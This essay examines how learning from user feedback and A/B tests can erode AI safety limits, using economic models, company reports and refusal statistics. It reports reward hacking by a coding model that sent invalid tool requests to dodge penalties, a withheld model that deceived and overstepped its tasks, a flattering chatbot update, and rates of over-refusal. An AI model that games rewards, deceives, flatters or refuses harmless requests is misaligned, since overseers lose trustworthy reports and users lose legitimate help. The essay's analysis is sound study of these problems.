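# Conflicts between usage-driven model improvement and safety limits on use

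## What is usage-driven improvement, and what counts as a safety limit?

Usage-driven improvement means making an AI model or product better with data, feedback or test results from the people who use it. Developers of recommender systems (the programs that choose which posts or videos a person sees next) have done this for years, and developers of chatbots and coding assistants now do it too. A safety limit is any rule or mechanism that restricts use to prevent harm. For example, a chatbot may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, and a companion app may bar children from using it.

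The two conflict because a company learns and earns money from use, while a safety limit that works reduces use by denying some people what they wanted from the product. Does the pressure to increase use weaken the limits over time? How strong is that pressure in recommender systems, in chat products, and in models that companies sell to other companies by the request? Some companies have kept limits that cost them money, and company rules, laws and outside inspectors exist partly to make them do so. What has counteracted the pressure in practice?

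### From one conversation to the next model

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is one of the fullest public accounts of the loop. It describes how the company built fifteen successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

Suppose a user asks one of these characters, a gruff chef, what to do with leftover rice. The model writes an answer. Whatever the user does next is a user signal, which is feedback that a company takes from use. It can be explicit: a thumbs up, a heart, a thumbs down, a written complaint. It can also be implicit, as when the user just keeps talking. (Meta's team counted a reply as a success on that measure if the user carried on within ten minutes.)

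The exchange then joins millions of others in a log. Software removes conversations that fail privacy and safety checks, then thins out the rest so that no single character supplies more than 3% of the sample. The rice question can then shape the next model in several ways. Annotators may compare two possible answers and mark the more engaging one. Alternatively, the team may pick the model best suited to the question from a pool of candidates and have it write several new answers. A scoring model rates them, and the team trains the next version to imitate the best one if its score clears a threshold. The team may also reuse the question as a practice prompt in reinforcement learning.

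*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes reinforcement learning in plain terms. The developer gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The developer repeats this over many prompts. The score is called the reward signal. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, combines several reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, and safe, and whether users like it.

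Users rarely say whether they like a reply. On Meta's general-purpose assistant, about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second model on a million logged replies, with and without hearts, to estimate the probability that a reply would earn one. This model can score as many answers as the training needs, without users having to see them. They combined its estimate with separate scores for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3), and tried weights of 0.1 and 0.3 for the predicted hearts.

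Before a new version reaches everyone, the company usually tries it on some live users in an A/B test: it gives randomly chosen people different versions and compares what they do. Meta typically put 10% of traffic on the new model and 10% on the current one for a week, then compared engagement, meaning measured use. Nie and colleagues split engagement in two. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test week in which a user was active at all. Depth is the average amount of activity among the users who were active. For either measure, the reported gain is

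lift (%) = 100 × (mean in the test group ÷ mean in the control group − 1).

If people with the new model were active on 3.3 days of the week and people with the old one on 3.0, breadth rose by 10%. The company releases the better version, people use it more, and the next log is larger. In *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (2024), the economist Andrei Hagiu describes the same loop in less technical terms. More data improves the product, a better product gets more usage, and more usage produces more data. He calls this data-enabled learning.

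At Meta, individual clicks played a smaller direct role in training than one might guess. Nie and colleagues found user signals noisy, relied mainly on annotators' preferences as the reward, and ended up using only two user signals (the thumbs up and the continued conversation) to select training examples. Users mattered more as a source of prompts and as the people whose behavior the A/B test measured.

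Other companies update their models more often. Meta's team deployed eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, report that they turn programmers' reactions into reward signals and ship a new version as often as every five hours.

Learning from use can also make a product do less, depending on what the company chooses to measure. When Cursor trained its autocomplete feature on live use, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the company had rewarded the number of suggestions, the model would presumably have made more of them and programmers would have accepted a smaller share.

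### Three gains from use

A company gets revenue, training data, and evidence about which version people prefer when people use its model. These benefits arrive together in a consumer chatbot, which makes them easy to treat as one thing, but the company can get one without the others when the customer is a business.

Training data is the gain that customers can most easily withhold. OpenAI may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, it does not by default train on what business customers send through its workplace products or its API, the paid interface through which other companies' software uses a model. The list of excluded products in OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* now also includes a healthcare version. Similarly, under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*,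 the company, which makes the Claude models, trains on consumer chats if the user allows it, but not on commercial or API use. It is less clear how freely consumers allow this, since for free users in particular, data may be part of what they give in return for the service. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* records that before September 2025 users had to turn training on, and that they now have to turn it off. Even if they turn it off, Anthropic may still process chats that its safety systems flag or that users report as feedback.

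A developer's promise not to train on customers' data is a real commitment to privacy, but customers can infer very little from it about whether the developer has a reason to want fewer refusals. For example, a bank might run its customer service on an API whose developer trains on none of the conversations. The developer still bills for the requests, so it could lose the account if its model turns away too many of the bank's customers. It can often still learn which version people prefer, too, by seeing which model the bank's engineers pick and whether traffic rises or falls after an update. OpenAI lists usage patterns among the things it looks at in A/B tests. Test users liked the April 2025 ChatGPT update, and that persuaded the company to launch it more than anything in the training data did. OpenAI withdrew the update days later because it flattered people.

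Hagiu distinguishes learning across users, where everyone's use improves everyone's product, from learning within one user, where the product improves only for the person or firm that supplied the data. A company can have a customized model that improves as its employees use it, while their data stays private and out of the general model. As the customized model improves, it becomes harder for the company to leave.

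Usage data can also help safety. Anthropic says it wants consumer chats partly to make its detection of harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. A company can set better limits when it sees how people misuse its product and how often it stops people who were doing nothing wrong.

### Kinds of safety limit

Safety limits act at different points, from the decision to release a model at all down to a single answer.

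- A withheld release keeps a whole model from the public. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had done badly on tests of whether it behaves as its makers intend: it deceived more readily than its predecessors and was more inclined to overstep its task, according to the company's head of safety systems, whose reasons Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, relays.
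- A restricted access tier opens a capability to some customers only. In OpenAI's *Rate limits*, a guide for developers who build on its models, the company suggests that they consider reserving bulk processing and automated social media posting for customers they trust.
- An age gate shuts out users below a certain age, as when a companion app closes romantic role-play to anyone under eighteen.
- A usage policy is a written rule about what customers may do, such as a ban on running scams, which the company enforces by suspending accounts.
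- A filter is separate software that checks what goes into a model or comes out of it. Meta's character system automatically rejects unsafe prompts and unsafe replies.
- A refusal is the model's own response declining a request, for instance from someone who wants help tracking a former partner's phone.
- A safety-based rate limit caps how much one person can do in a given time, in order to prevent harm. OpenAI advises developers to set such a cap for each user, by the day, week or month, against automated and high-volume misuse, and to consider a hard stop or a manual review for anyone who goes over it.

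Filters and refusals look identical to the user, but a filter is separate from the model and stays the same until someone changes it. A refusal is part of the model's trained behavior, so any training that changes the model can also change its refusals, even if nobody intended it to.

### Limits that exist for other reasons

Many rate limits have nothing to do with harm. A rate limit caps how much one user or customer may use a system in a given time. OpenAI says it sets them to stop anyone flooding the service with requests, to share access fairly, and to manage the load on its servers. It classes the first reason as preventing abuse, but its example of abuse is overloading the service. Developers get higher limits automatically once they have bought enough credits ($5 in total for the first paid tier, $500 for the top one), which would be a poor way to screen for dangerous customers.

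These limits change with the supply of hardware. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, Anthropic announced that it was doubling the five-hour limits on its coding assistant, Claude Code, and taking over the whole capacity of a SpaceX data center, with more than 220,000 chips. Anthropic's chief executive said on stage in May 2026 that the purpose of the deal was to raise limits for subscribers, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). The increase was not based on a finding that coding assistants had become less risky.

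OpenAI imposed both kinds of limit within a month. In September 2026 it paused new sign-ups for its $200-a-month plan because demand for a new model, GPT-6 Astra, had exceeded its computing capacity. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups as ‘unprecedented’ demand* that OpenAI had first given the model to only a handful of enterprise customers, also to buy time to add capacity. Less than three weeks after the pause, news came that GPT-6.1 Astra would not be released at all. From outside, both the pause and the cancellation look like a company turning customers away. One quick way to tell them apart is to ask whether the limit would remain if the company had all the chips it wanted. In that case, OpenAI would have kept sign-ups open but still cancelled the release.

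Only some refusals are safety limits. Refusing to print the full lyrics of a recent song protects a copyright and keeps the company from being sued. Refusing to joke about a head of state may mostly protect the company's reputation. These refusals reduce use, as others do, but a company might drop the lyrics refusal once it signs a license, with no loss of safety. A useful test is who would be hurt if the model answered. Sometimes more than one party would be. Refusing to make sexual images of a real person protects that person, keeps the company within the law in many places, and spares it a scandal. It counts as a safety limit because the harm to the person would be reason enough to refuse.

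### Erosion

Erosion is the weakening of a safety limit over time without evidence that the risk it addresses has fallen. A company can erode a limit without repealing it, for example by raising the score at which a filter blocks a message, no longer suspending accounts under a policy that stays on its website, or letting an age gate accept any birth date the user enters.

The part of the definition about evidence matters most because many limits should be loosened. Over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request, protects nobody. False refusals on Meta's user traffic fell from over 20% of responses to under 5% across the fifteen versions. Progress was slower on the company's internal test conversations, where the rate rose above 30% in the fifth and sixth versions and later settled around 20%. Nie and colleagues attribute the swings to over-cautious safety tuning that later versions corrected.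 This appears to be a large and justified loosening.

It is hard to be sure from that number alone. A language model did part of the judging of which refusals were false, so the figure depends on how accurate its judgments were. False refusals would also fall if the model being tested were becoming more compliant with all requests, so we also need to measure how often it still declines harmful ones. If that rate holds steady while false refusals fall, the limit has become more precise. If both fall and nobody can point to a reason why the danger is smaller, the limit has eroded, even if every user is happier.

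The awkward case is a company that drops a limit because a competitor's product already gives the same answer to anyone who asks. The company can argue, with some justification, that its own refusal no longer prevents anything. But the competitor's product makes the limit less effective without reducing the risk. If every company reasons this way, the limits can all disappear without anyone showing that the danger has passed.

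## How much does use improve a model?

When a safety limit turns people away, the company loses what it would have learned from them. This loss matters only if the company couldn't have learned the same things as easily elsewhere. For some abilities, users clearly do provide information that is harder to get elsewhere. For example, Cursor used programmers' reactions to train its autocomplete to recognize when not to make a suggestion. Users seem to have contributed much less to the large recent gains in mathematics and science.

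### Learning from everyone and learning from one person

Hagiu worked out the theory of data-enabled learning with another economist, Julian Wright. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model two firms, an incumbent and an entrant, that compete on price for the same customers, period after period. The value of firm i's product to a customer is

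value = sᵢ + fᵢ(Nᵢ).

Here sᵢ is what the product would be worth without any learning, and Nᵢ is the amount of past use the firm has learned from. The firm's learning curve, fᵢ, is how much value that past use adds. It never falls as past use grows, and it eventually goes flat because the firm has nothing left to learn.

N is the number of past customers the firm has had when a product learns across users, as Google Maps does when it uses drivers' trips to improve its traffic forecasts. When a product learns within one user, as a thermostat does when it picks up its owner's habits, N is only the number of times that person has used it.

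People often call both learning across users and learning within one user network effects, but they work differently. A telephone is useful because other people have one now. A product that has learned across users is useful because of people who used it in the past, even if all of them have since left. A new customer can therefore choose whichever product is better today without guessing what others will do. Learning within one user involves no network, but it raises that user's cost of switching to a rival. Customers who foresee that cost want a lower price before they commit, so in the economic model the winning firm earns less from this kind of learning than from learning across users.

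A true network effect can still arise when a product learns both from each user's habits and from its users as a whole. People who expect a search engine to become harder to leave as it learns their habits will want to choose one that others will keep improving. Hagiu and Wright think Google's search benefits from this even though anyone can switch to Bing for free. A chatbot that remembers its user and also trains on everyone's conversations fits the same description. However, in a later policy article, *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright conclude that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and lock people in less.

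### When a lead lasts

Whether the incumbent keeps its lead depends on both firms' learning curves, including the parts they have yet to climb. The entrant wins the market if its product's stand-alone advantage, s_E − s_I, is at least

Δ = (1 − δ) × Σ δʲ [f_I(N_I + j) − f_E(N_E + j)], summed over j = 0, 1, 2, …

The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of each period relative to the one before. Δ is thus a weighted average of the value the incumbent would get from learning if the incumbent won every period from now on, minus the same average for the entrant if the entrant won every period.

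Suppose the incumbent has learned all it can, and its learning is worth $10 a period to each customer. The entrant has no data yet, but its better algorithm would add $7 after one period of sales and $14 after two or more. If δ is 0.9, the entrant's discounted average is 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 7) + 0.81 × 14, or $11.97. The entrant wins even if its product is otherwise worth $1.97 less, because its future gains justify selling below cost at first. If δ is 0.5, its average drops to $5.25 and the incumbent keeps the market.

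That result depends on prices. If both products are free, the entrant can't offer a lower price, so customers compare only today's quality. With learning across users, the incumbent then wins at either value of δ. A head start is therefore probably more valuable for free chatbots than for models that companies charge for by the request.

Hagiu and Wright expect many learning curves to be S-shaped, with slow improvement from the first data, fast improvement from the next, and slow improvement again from the last. Once two competing firms are both on the steep part, anything that moves both nearer the top shrinks the leader's advantage, because the leader has less time left to benefit from it. Hagiu and Wright's *Is knowledge power?* (2021) gives smart thermostats as an example of a short curve. A thermostat learns its owner's preferred temperatures quickly, and Nest, which made the first one,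 now faces strong competition from ecobee and Honeywell.

### Competing for the people who supply the data

In that model, a firm learns automatically from whatever it sells. But often a firm has to experiment, and some of its users get a worse product while it does. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) studies two such firms. Each firm repeatedly chooses among options of unknown quality and can learn an option's quality only by giving it to a user. (Computer scientists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines.) Users arrive one at a time and pick a firm, and only that firm sees the result. The firms compete on quality, with no prices.

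If every user picks whichever firm looks better at that moment, a firm's best strategy in the theoretical version is to be "greedy", which means always offering the option that looks best now and never experimenting. Users are then served badly because neither firm finds out whether a better option exists. The greedy firm often won in simulations too. Its rival lost some users by experimenting, so it had less data to learn from, fell further behind and lost more users. The paper calls this a death spiral.

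Gentler competition reverses this. When a small share of users choose at random, both firms always have some people to learn from, and a firm that learns sufficiently better than its rival eventually wins all the other users. A head start also helps, because the first firm to enter can experiment before it has a rival. Aridor and colleagues found that even a small initial advantage in data could grow into a large difference in market share.

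The assumption that matters most for AI companies is that a firm can learn only from users who choose it. A chatbot company can also run automated tests or pay people to compare answers, so it can experiment without driving customers away. The death spiral seems most likely for qualities that only live users can judge.

Data from a firm's own users is also a skewed sample. *Competing AI* (Ginart, Zhang and Kwon, 2021) simulated several prediction programs that used the same learning method and started with a few random examples each. Thousands of simulated users each picked one program, and only that program received the user's data. When users could tell fairly well which program was right for them, the programs specialized. In one simulation, four neural networks learned to recognize five hand gestures, and each became good at one or two and poor at the rest. The competing programs were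 less accurate on the population as a whole than programs that received the same number of randomly drawn examples. The same mechanism could make a chatbot better for the people who already like it without improving it for anyone else.

Someone also has to turn the data into improvements. Gurkan and de Véricourt's *Contracting, Pricing, and Data Collection Under the AI Flywheel Effect* considers a firm with no machine-learning expertise that hires a supplier to build its algorithm. Data from users in the first of two periods can improve the product in the second. The firm cannot dictate how hard the supplier works, so it has to give the supplier an incentive, and new data changes how much the supplier's effort is worth.

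The firm sets the product's price too low if that effort matters more as data accumulate, and too high if it matters less. Collecting more data per user raises the firm's profit only up to a point, after which profit may fall. One plausible reason is that a supplier who expects the data to improve the product anyway has less reason to work on it. Hagiu adds practical reasons to doubt that products improve by themselves, since fully automatic loops are very rare and companies keep paying to gather, clean and secure the data.

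### What the measurements show

Economists measured the returns to user data before chatbots existed. In a study of internet search cited by Hagiu and Wright, Schaefer and colleagues (2018) found that results improved with more data on previous searches, and that information about the individual searcher was particularly valuable. Bajari and colleagues (2018), who studied forecasting at a large retailer, are among those who argue that each additional batch of data adds less than the last. Aridor and colleagues object that this argument leaves out competition between firms, where a small improvement can also win the next users and their data.

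Cursor has published some of the clearest figures for language models. Its autocomplete feature, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day, and programmers accept or ignore each suggestion it shows. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they turned those reactions into a reward signal. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

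0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on jumps to other places in the code.

This method needs reactions to the version that the company is currently training, because reactions to an older version would give a misleading estimate of which way to adjust the model. Cursor therefore collected reactions to each version, updated the model and released it again every one and a half to two hours.

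The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If programmers used to accept 25 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, still accept about 25, and ignore 54 instead of 75. The model had learned from users when to interrupt, which is valuable to someone trying to concentrate, but these numbers give little sign that it had become better at writing code.

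Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Each training cycle uses billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from live sessions. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues found that the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Response time also fell by 10.3%, so faster answers may explain some of the drop in complaints. These gains are useful, and a company that updates its model several times a day could accumulate many of them, but they are modest for so much data.

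One reason is that whether a programmer keeps or deletes code is a noisy signal of its quality. A programmer may delete good code because the plan changed, or keep bad code because nobody has tested it yet. Jackson and colleagues, like Meta's team, ran into this problem and needed large batches before they saw any progress.

The model can also learn to exploit flaws in the reward, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer sent an invalid request to a tool, such as a broken command to read a file. Composer learned to send invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples were not penalized. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward could not penalize code it had not written. Editing rates would have fallen steeply if Cursor's engineers had not noticed the trend and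 changed the reward. They argue that reward hacking is easier to catch with live users than in simulated tasks, because people trying to get work done will complain.

### Ways to improve a model without users

A company that lacks user data can often buy a substitute. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) describes deals worth tens to hundreds of millions of dollars for proprietary data. Hagiu thinks that buying data is easier than acquiring users, and that public data sets and open models make it harder to build a lead that competitors can't overcome. He makes an exception for firms whose customer data is unique, but he considers such firms rare.

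Developers can also make their own training tasks. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a developer gives the model a mathematics problem or a piece of broken software, and a program scores the result by checking the answer or running the code. The score does not depend on how anyone feels about the result, and the developer can repeat the process millions of times without customers.

This kind of training seems to have produced much of the recent progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the research group's index of AI capabilities began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when the leading developers adopted reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, thinks the likely cause is that models now reason at length before they answer, a skill they learn mainly through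 training on checkable tasks. The timing does not prove that this training caused the faster progress, since the number of chatbot users was also growing then.

Cursor itself relies heavily on work that needs no users. *Composer 2.5* describes a model that Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. A competitor with no users could have started from the same open model. Cursor credits Composer 2.5's improvement over the previous version to more training, more complex practice environments and new learning methods. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that, on an independent index of coding agents, Composer 2.5 beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 when those models ran at lower reasoning settings.

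Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Outside estimates of that progress are also high. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year, so developers need only about a sixth as much computing power as a year earlier to train a model of the same ability.

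Kaplan was comparing better methods with greater computing power, not with user data, so this doesn't show that user data is worthless. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that "algorithmic progress" usually covers better data as well as better algorithms, so some of the sixfold gain could come from users. But Kaplan's statement fits the other evidence that a developer can make a model much more capable without first gaining more users.

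### Which abilities improve with use

Users teach a company most about things that only users can judge. A program can check whether code runs, but it cannot easily determine whether an explanation was too long or whether the person wanted a question answered before any work began. Jackson and colleagues write of Composer that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. When Cursor worked on Composer 2.5's communication style and how much effort it put into each task, it found that existing benchmarks captured these qualities poorly, though they mattered in practice.

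Use also helps with rare cases. Hagiu and Wright suggest that a collision-warning system like Mobileye's might reach 90% accuracy after a moderate number of miles and need far more to reach 99.99%. Each of those later miles improves accuracy less, but together they make the system safe enough to trust. The same holds for unusual search queries, and probably for requests that a chatbot receives only once in a million conversations.

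Some data does not exist until a product launches. The start-up x.ai (unrelated to Elon Musk's AI company of the same name) made an assistant that arranged meetings by email. Google had vast numbers of emails and calendar entries but, as x.ai's founder pointed out, no record of how people reply when a machine tries to negotiate a meeting time. Data on how people respond to coding agents was similarly missing when those agents were new.

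An advantage of this kind can disappear. Speech-recognition software once needed long practice with each speaker's voice, and a customer who had trained one program was reluctant to start again with another. Developers then trained systems on large existing databases, and these recognized new speakers' words with little or no practice. Rivals can also copy any improvement they can see, such as a better layout, without the data that led to it.

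Use appears to improve models least in mathematics, science and long chains of reasoning. Most users cannot tell a correct proof from one that is merely plausible, but a program can check answers that have a testable form. Consistent with this, versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals reportedly gained little in science or reasoning. A company that refuses more requests therefore loses very little that would improve its next model's mathematics. It does lose some evidence about tone and about rare requests, including those it refuses, because it never sees how users would have reacted to an answer.

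## Why would a company that learns from use loosen its limits?

When a company that learns from use refuses a request, it loses what it would have learned from the exchange as well as the revenue. Whether it loosens its limits as a result depends mostly on who bears the consequences of the harm that follows, and on whether that harm drives users away.

### A model of strictness

Consider a company that chooses how strict to make its limits. This is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let s stand for strictness, from 0 (the company answers everything) to 1 (it blocks everything that might do harm). Stricter limits reduce use:

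use = Q(1 − as).

Q is the amount of use without any limits, and a is the share of it that the strictest limits would cost. Each use earns a margin m now. It also has a learning value v, which is what the company expects to earn later because that exchange improved its product. Loose limits cause harm:

harm = H(1 − s)².

H is the harm with no limits at all. The square makes harm grow slowly at first and then faster, on the assumption that a company relaxing its limits starts with the least dangerous requests. The company bears only a share λ (lambda) of the harm, through lawsuits, fines and lost reputation, and other people bear the rest. Its profit is

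(m + v)Q(1 − as) − λH(1 − s)².

Making the limits slightly stricter costs the company (m + v)aQ in lost use for each unit of s, and saves it 2λH(1 − s) in harm. Profit is highest where these are equal, so the company chooses

1 − s = (m + v)aQ / (2λH).

The left side is how loose the limits are. Looseness rises with the value of each use and with the share of use lost to the limits, and it falls as the company pays for more of the harm.

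Let Q = 100, a = 0.1, m = 1, λ = 0.25 and H = 100. A company that learns nothing from use (v = 0) chooses a looseness of 10/50 = 0.2, or a strictness of 0.8. If each use is worth as much in learning as in margin (v = 1), looseness doubles to 0.4 and strictness falls to 0.6.

| Case | Strictness | Use | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning (v = 0) | 0.8 | 92 | 4 |
| Learning (v = 1) | 0.6 | 94 | 16 |
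| Learning, and competition doubles a to 0.2 | 0.2 | 96 | 64 |
| Learning, and the company bears all the harm (λ = 1) | 0.9 | 91 | 1 |

The move from 0.8 to 0.6 adds only two uses, each worth 2 to the company that learns. Total harm rises by 12, of which the company bears 3 and other people bear 9. The company still gains 1 overall.

Learning from use loosens the limits of even the strictest company in the table, but only from 0.95 to 0.9, because that company pays for all the damage. In practice, λ is usually well below 1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, such as people shown in sexual images without their consent, so companies may have too little reason to prevent them. Liability law is one way to raise λ.

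Strictness can also drop by the same amount because the danger has fallen. If H halves to 50, even a company that learns nothing from use rightly lowers its strictness from 0.8 to 0.6. Someone who watches only the limits can't tell this apart from erosion.

### What competition does to the cost of a limit

Competition can push a company to loosen its limits because a user whose request is refused can take it to a rival. A company may also lose customers while it tests a model that a less cautious rival would already have released.

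The pressure to loosen limits may be greatest on companies that are behind their competitors. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competed with an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain their decisions. People playing a game have much less at stake than a company's managers, so this is weak evidence about the size of the effect in companies.

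*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion using a model of a race in which a firm that skips precautions develops faster but risks a disaster that destroys its gains. Suppose skipping precautions doubles a firm's speed, the prize is large compared with the cost of precautions, and no regulator can catch firms that skip them. The payoffs then imply that two firms would earn more in total if both took precautions whenever the risk of disaster is above 50%. But firms that copy whichever strategy is earning more will settle on skipping precautions until the risk passes about 83%. The totals exclude harm to anyone else, and including it would widen the gap between the two thresholds.

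### How far to trust the formula

The size of these effects depends on the shape of the harm curve. If harm were H(1 − s), without the square, the company in the example would keep the strictest limits until v passed 1.5 and then drop them all at once. A higher v never makes the company stricter in either version.

Also, the relevant v is the learning value of the requests that limits block, which may be higher or lower than that of the average request.

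*RefusalBench* (2026) tested leading models on biological research prompts in several tiers of risk. Ranking the models by how often they refused gave a misleading picture of safety, because some models' refusals tracked the risk of the request much better than others'. The difference was large enough to reverse the order of some models.

A company can avoid this trade-off by making its limit more precise. It then turns away fewer harmless requests and loses less use at the same level of protection. If the company that learns from use halves *a* to 0.05, its best strictness rises back to 0.8, so better targeting would offset the whole effect of learning in this example.

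### When harm drives users away

So far users have reacted to refusals but not to harm. Suppose harm also drives people away, so that use falls by a further k(1 − s)². The company now chooses

1 − s = (m + v)aQ / (2[λH + (m + v)k]).

Learning value appears in the denominator too, because the company can't learn from users who have left. With k = 25 and v = 1, strictness is about 0.87, compared with 0.6 when users did not react to harm. However large v grows, strictness never falls below 0.8. A company that cares almost only about learning will choose the strictness that brings the most use, and very loose limits would drive away more people than they attract.

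That floor depends on k. If k is only 5, the floor is zero, and strictness approaches zero as the learning value rises.

For k to be large, the people harmed must be users, notice the harm, connect it to the product, and be able to leave. A bank whose customer-service chatbot insults people will hear about it quickly and can change suppliers. A woman whose former partner used a chatbot to find her new address may never have used the product, in which case she has no subscription to cancel. Someone who enjoys a chatbot's flattery may not regard it as harm.

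Users may also be unable to tell a safe product from an unsafe one. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators who each copy whatever works best for others in their position. Safe development costs extra, so developers cut corners unless a regulator is likely to punish them. In the basic version, regulators always do better by avoiding the cost of enforcement, however severe the punishments on paper. Users can improve the outcome without inspecting products if they can see each regulator's record and refuse to adopt AI when that record is bad. Regulators then have a reason to enforce the rules, and developers build safely as long as enforcement isn't too expensive.

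Customers who can recognize safety may pay for it as they would for any other quality. A choice experiment can estimate how much. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), each respondent chose six times between two hypothetical AI plans, or neither. The plans differed in monthly price and in whether people reviewed the conversations, the company trained on them, or answers contained sponsored content. Dividing a feature's effect on choices by the effect of price gives its value in dollars. The plans did not differ in their safety limits, but researchers could price an age gate in the same way. That estimate would cover what users will pay to protect themselves and perhaps their families, but would omit most of what a limit is worth to strangers.

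Some customers want fewer limits. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. A company that limits two kinds of use can therefore lose customers entirely, including all the harmless work they would have done with its models.

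### Companies measure use daily and harm rarely

The formula treats the company as one person who knows how much harm each limit prevents. In a real company, a product team sees usage every day, while serious harm is rare and often discovered months later.

Economists call this a multitask problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks, some of which are hard to measure. If a school pays teachers by their students' test scores, teachers may stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and drill what is on the test. A factory worker paid by the piece may make more pieces of worse quality, or wear out the machines.

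Suppose a manager has two tasks, to increase use and to prevent harm, and the employer can pay a bonus at rate α on a measure of each. A noisy measure makes the manager's pay unpredictable. A manager who dislikes risk needs compensation for this, equal to

½rα²σ²,

where r is the strength of that dislike and σ² is the variance of the measure. Measures of harm are very noisy, so a large bonus for preventing it is expensive. But the two tasks compete for the same hours, and a large bonus for use would pull the manager's attention away from harm. Holmstrom and Milgrom's surprising conclusion is that the employer should then weaken the bonus for use as well, and may do best to pay a fixed salary.

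An A/B test can detect a small rise in usage more easily than a doubling of rare injuries. In a week-long test with a million users in each group, an increase in the average number of active days from 3.00 under a stricter version to 3.03 under a looser one would stand out clearly from chance variation. But if the stricter version led to an average of one serious injury per million users a week and the looser version to two, the looser group would show no more injuries than the stricter group about 39% of the time, even if the company heard of every injury before the test ended.

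A team that notices only half of the harm acts as though λ were half its true size. In the strictness model, it would choose a strictness of 0.6 instead of 0.8, even if it learned nothing from users.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two remedies. When an employer can't measure how well people do something, it can restrict what they may do, for instance by forbidding the release of any version that fails a safety test. It can also give the easily measured tasks to one person and the others to someone else, which would favor a safety team whose pay does not depend on use. Both remedies assume that the employer wants to prevent the harm, and a company that bears a quarter of the harm may not want this very much.

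### Refused requests leave no evidence

Even a company that tries hard to measure harm has a gap in its data, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) describes a decision-maker who sees how a case turns out only if they accept it. A bank, for example, finds out whether a borrower repays only if it made the loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of a judge who detains a defendant before trial and so never observes what that person would have done if released. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that the data for judging a new system therefore come from the decision process it is meant to improve.

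When a chatbot refuses to help someone track a former partner, the log may record a thumbs down and an abandoned conversation, but it can't record any stalking that the refusal prevented. An analyst who reads only the log will therefore see the limit's drawbacks but not its benefits.

Missing data can also keep a bad limit in place. A bank that never lends to a certain group will not discover that people in that group would have repaid. Similarly, a company whose chatbot refuses a whole category of medical questions has few chances to learn that most of the answers would have been harmless. Missing data favors looser limits mainly when a company treats complaints and lost sessions as evidence against a limit and has no evidence for the limit to weigh against them.

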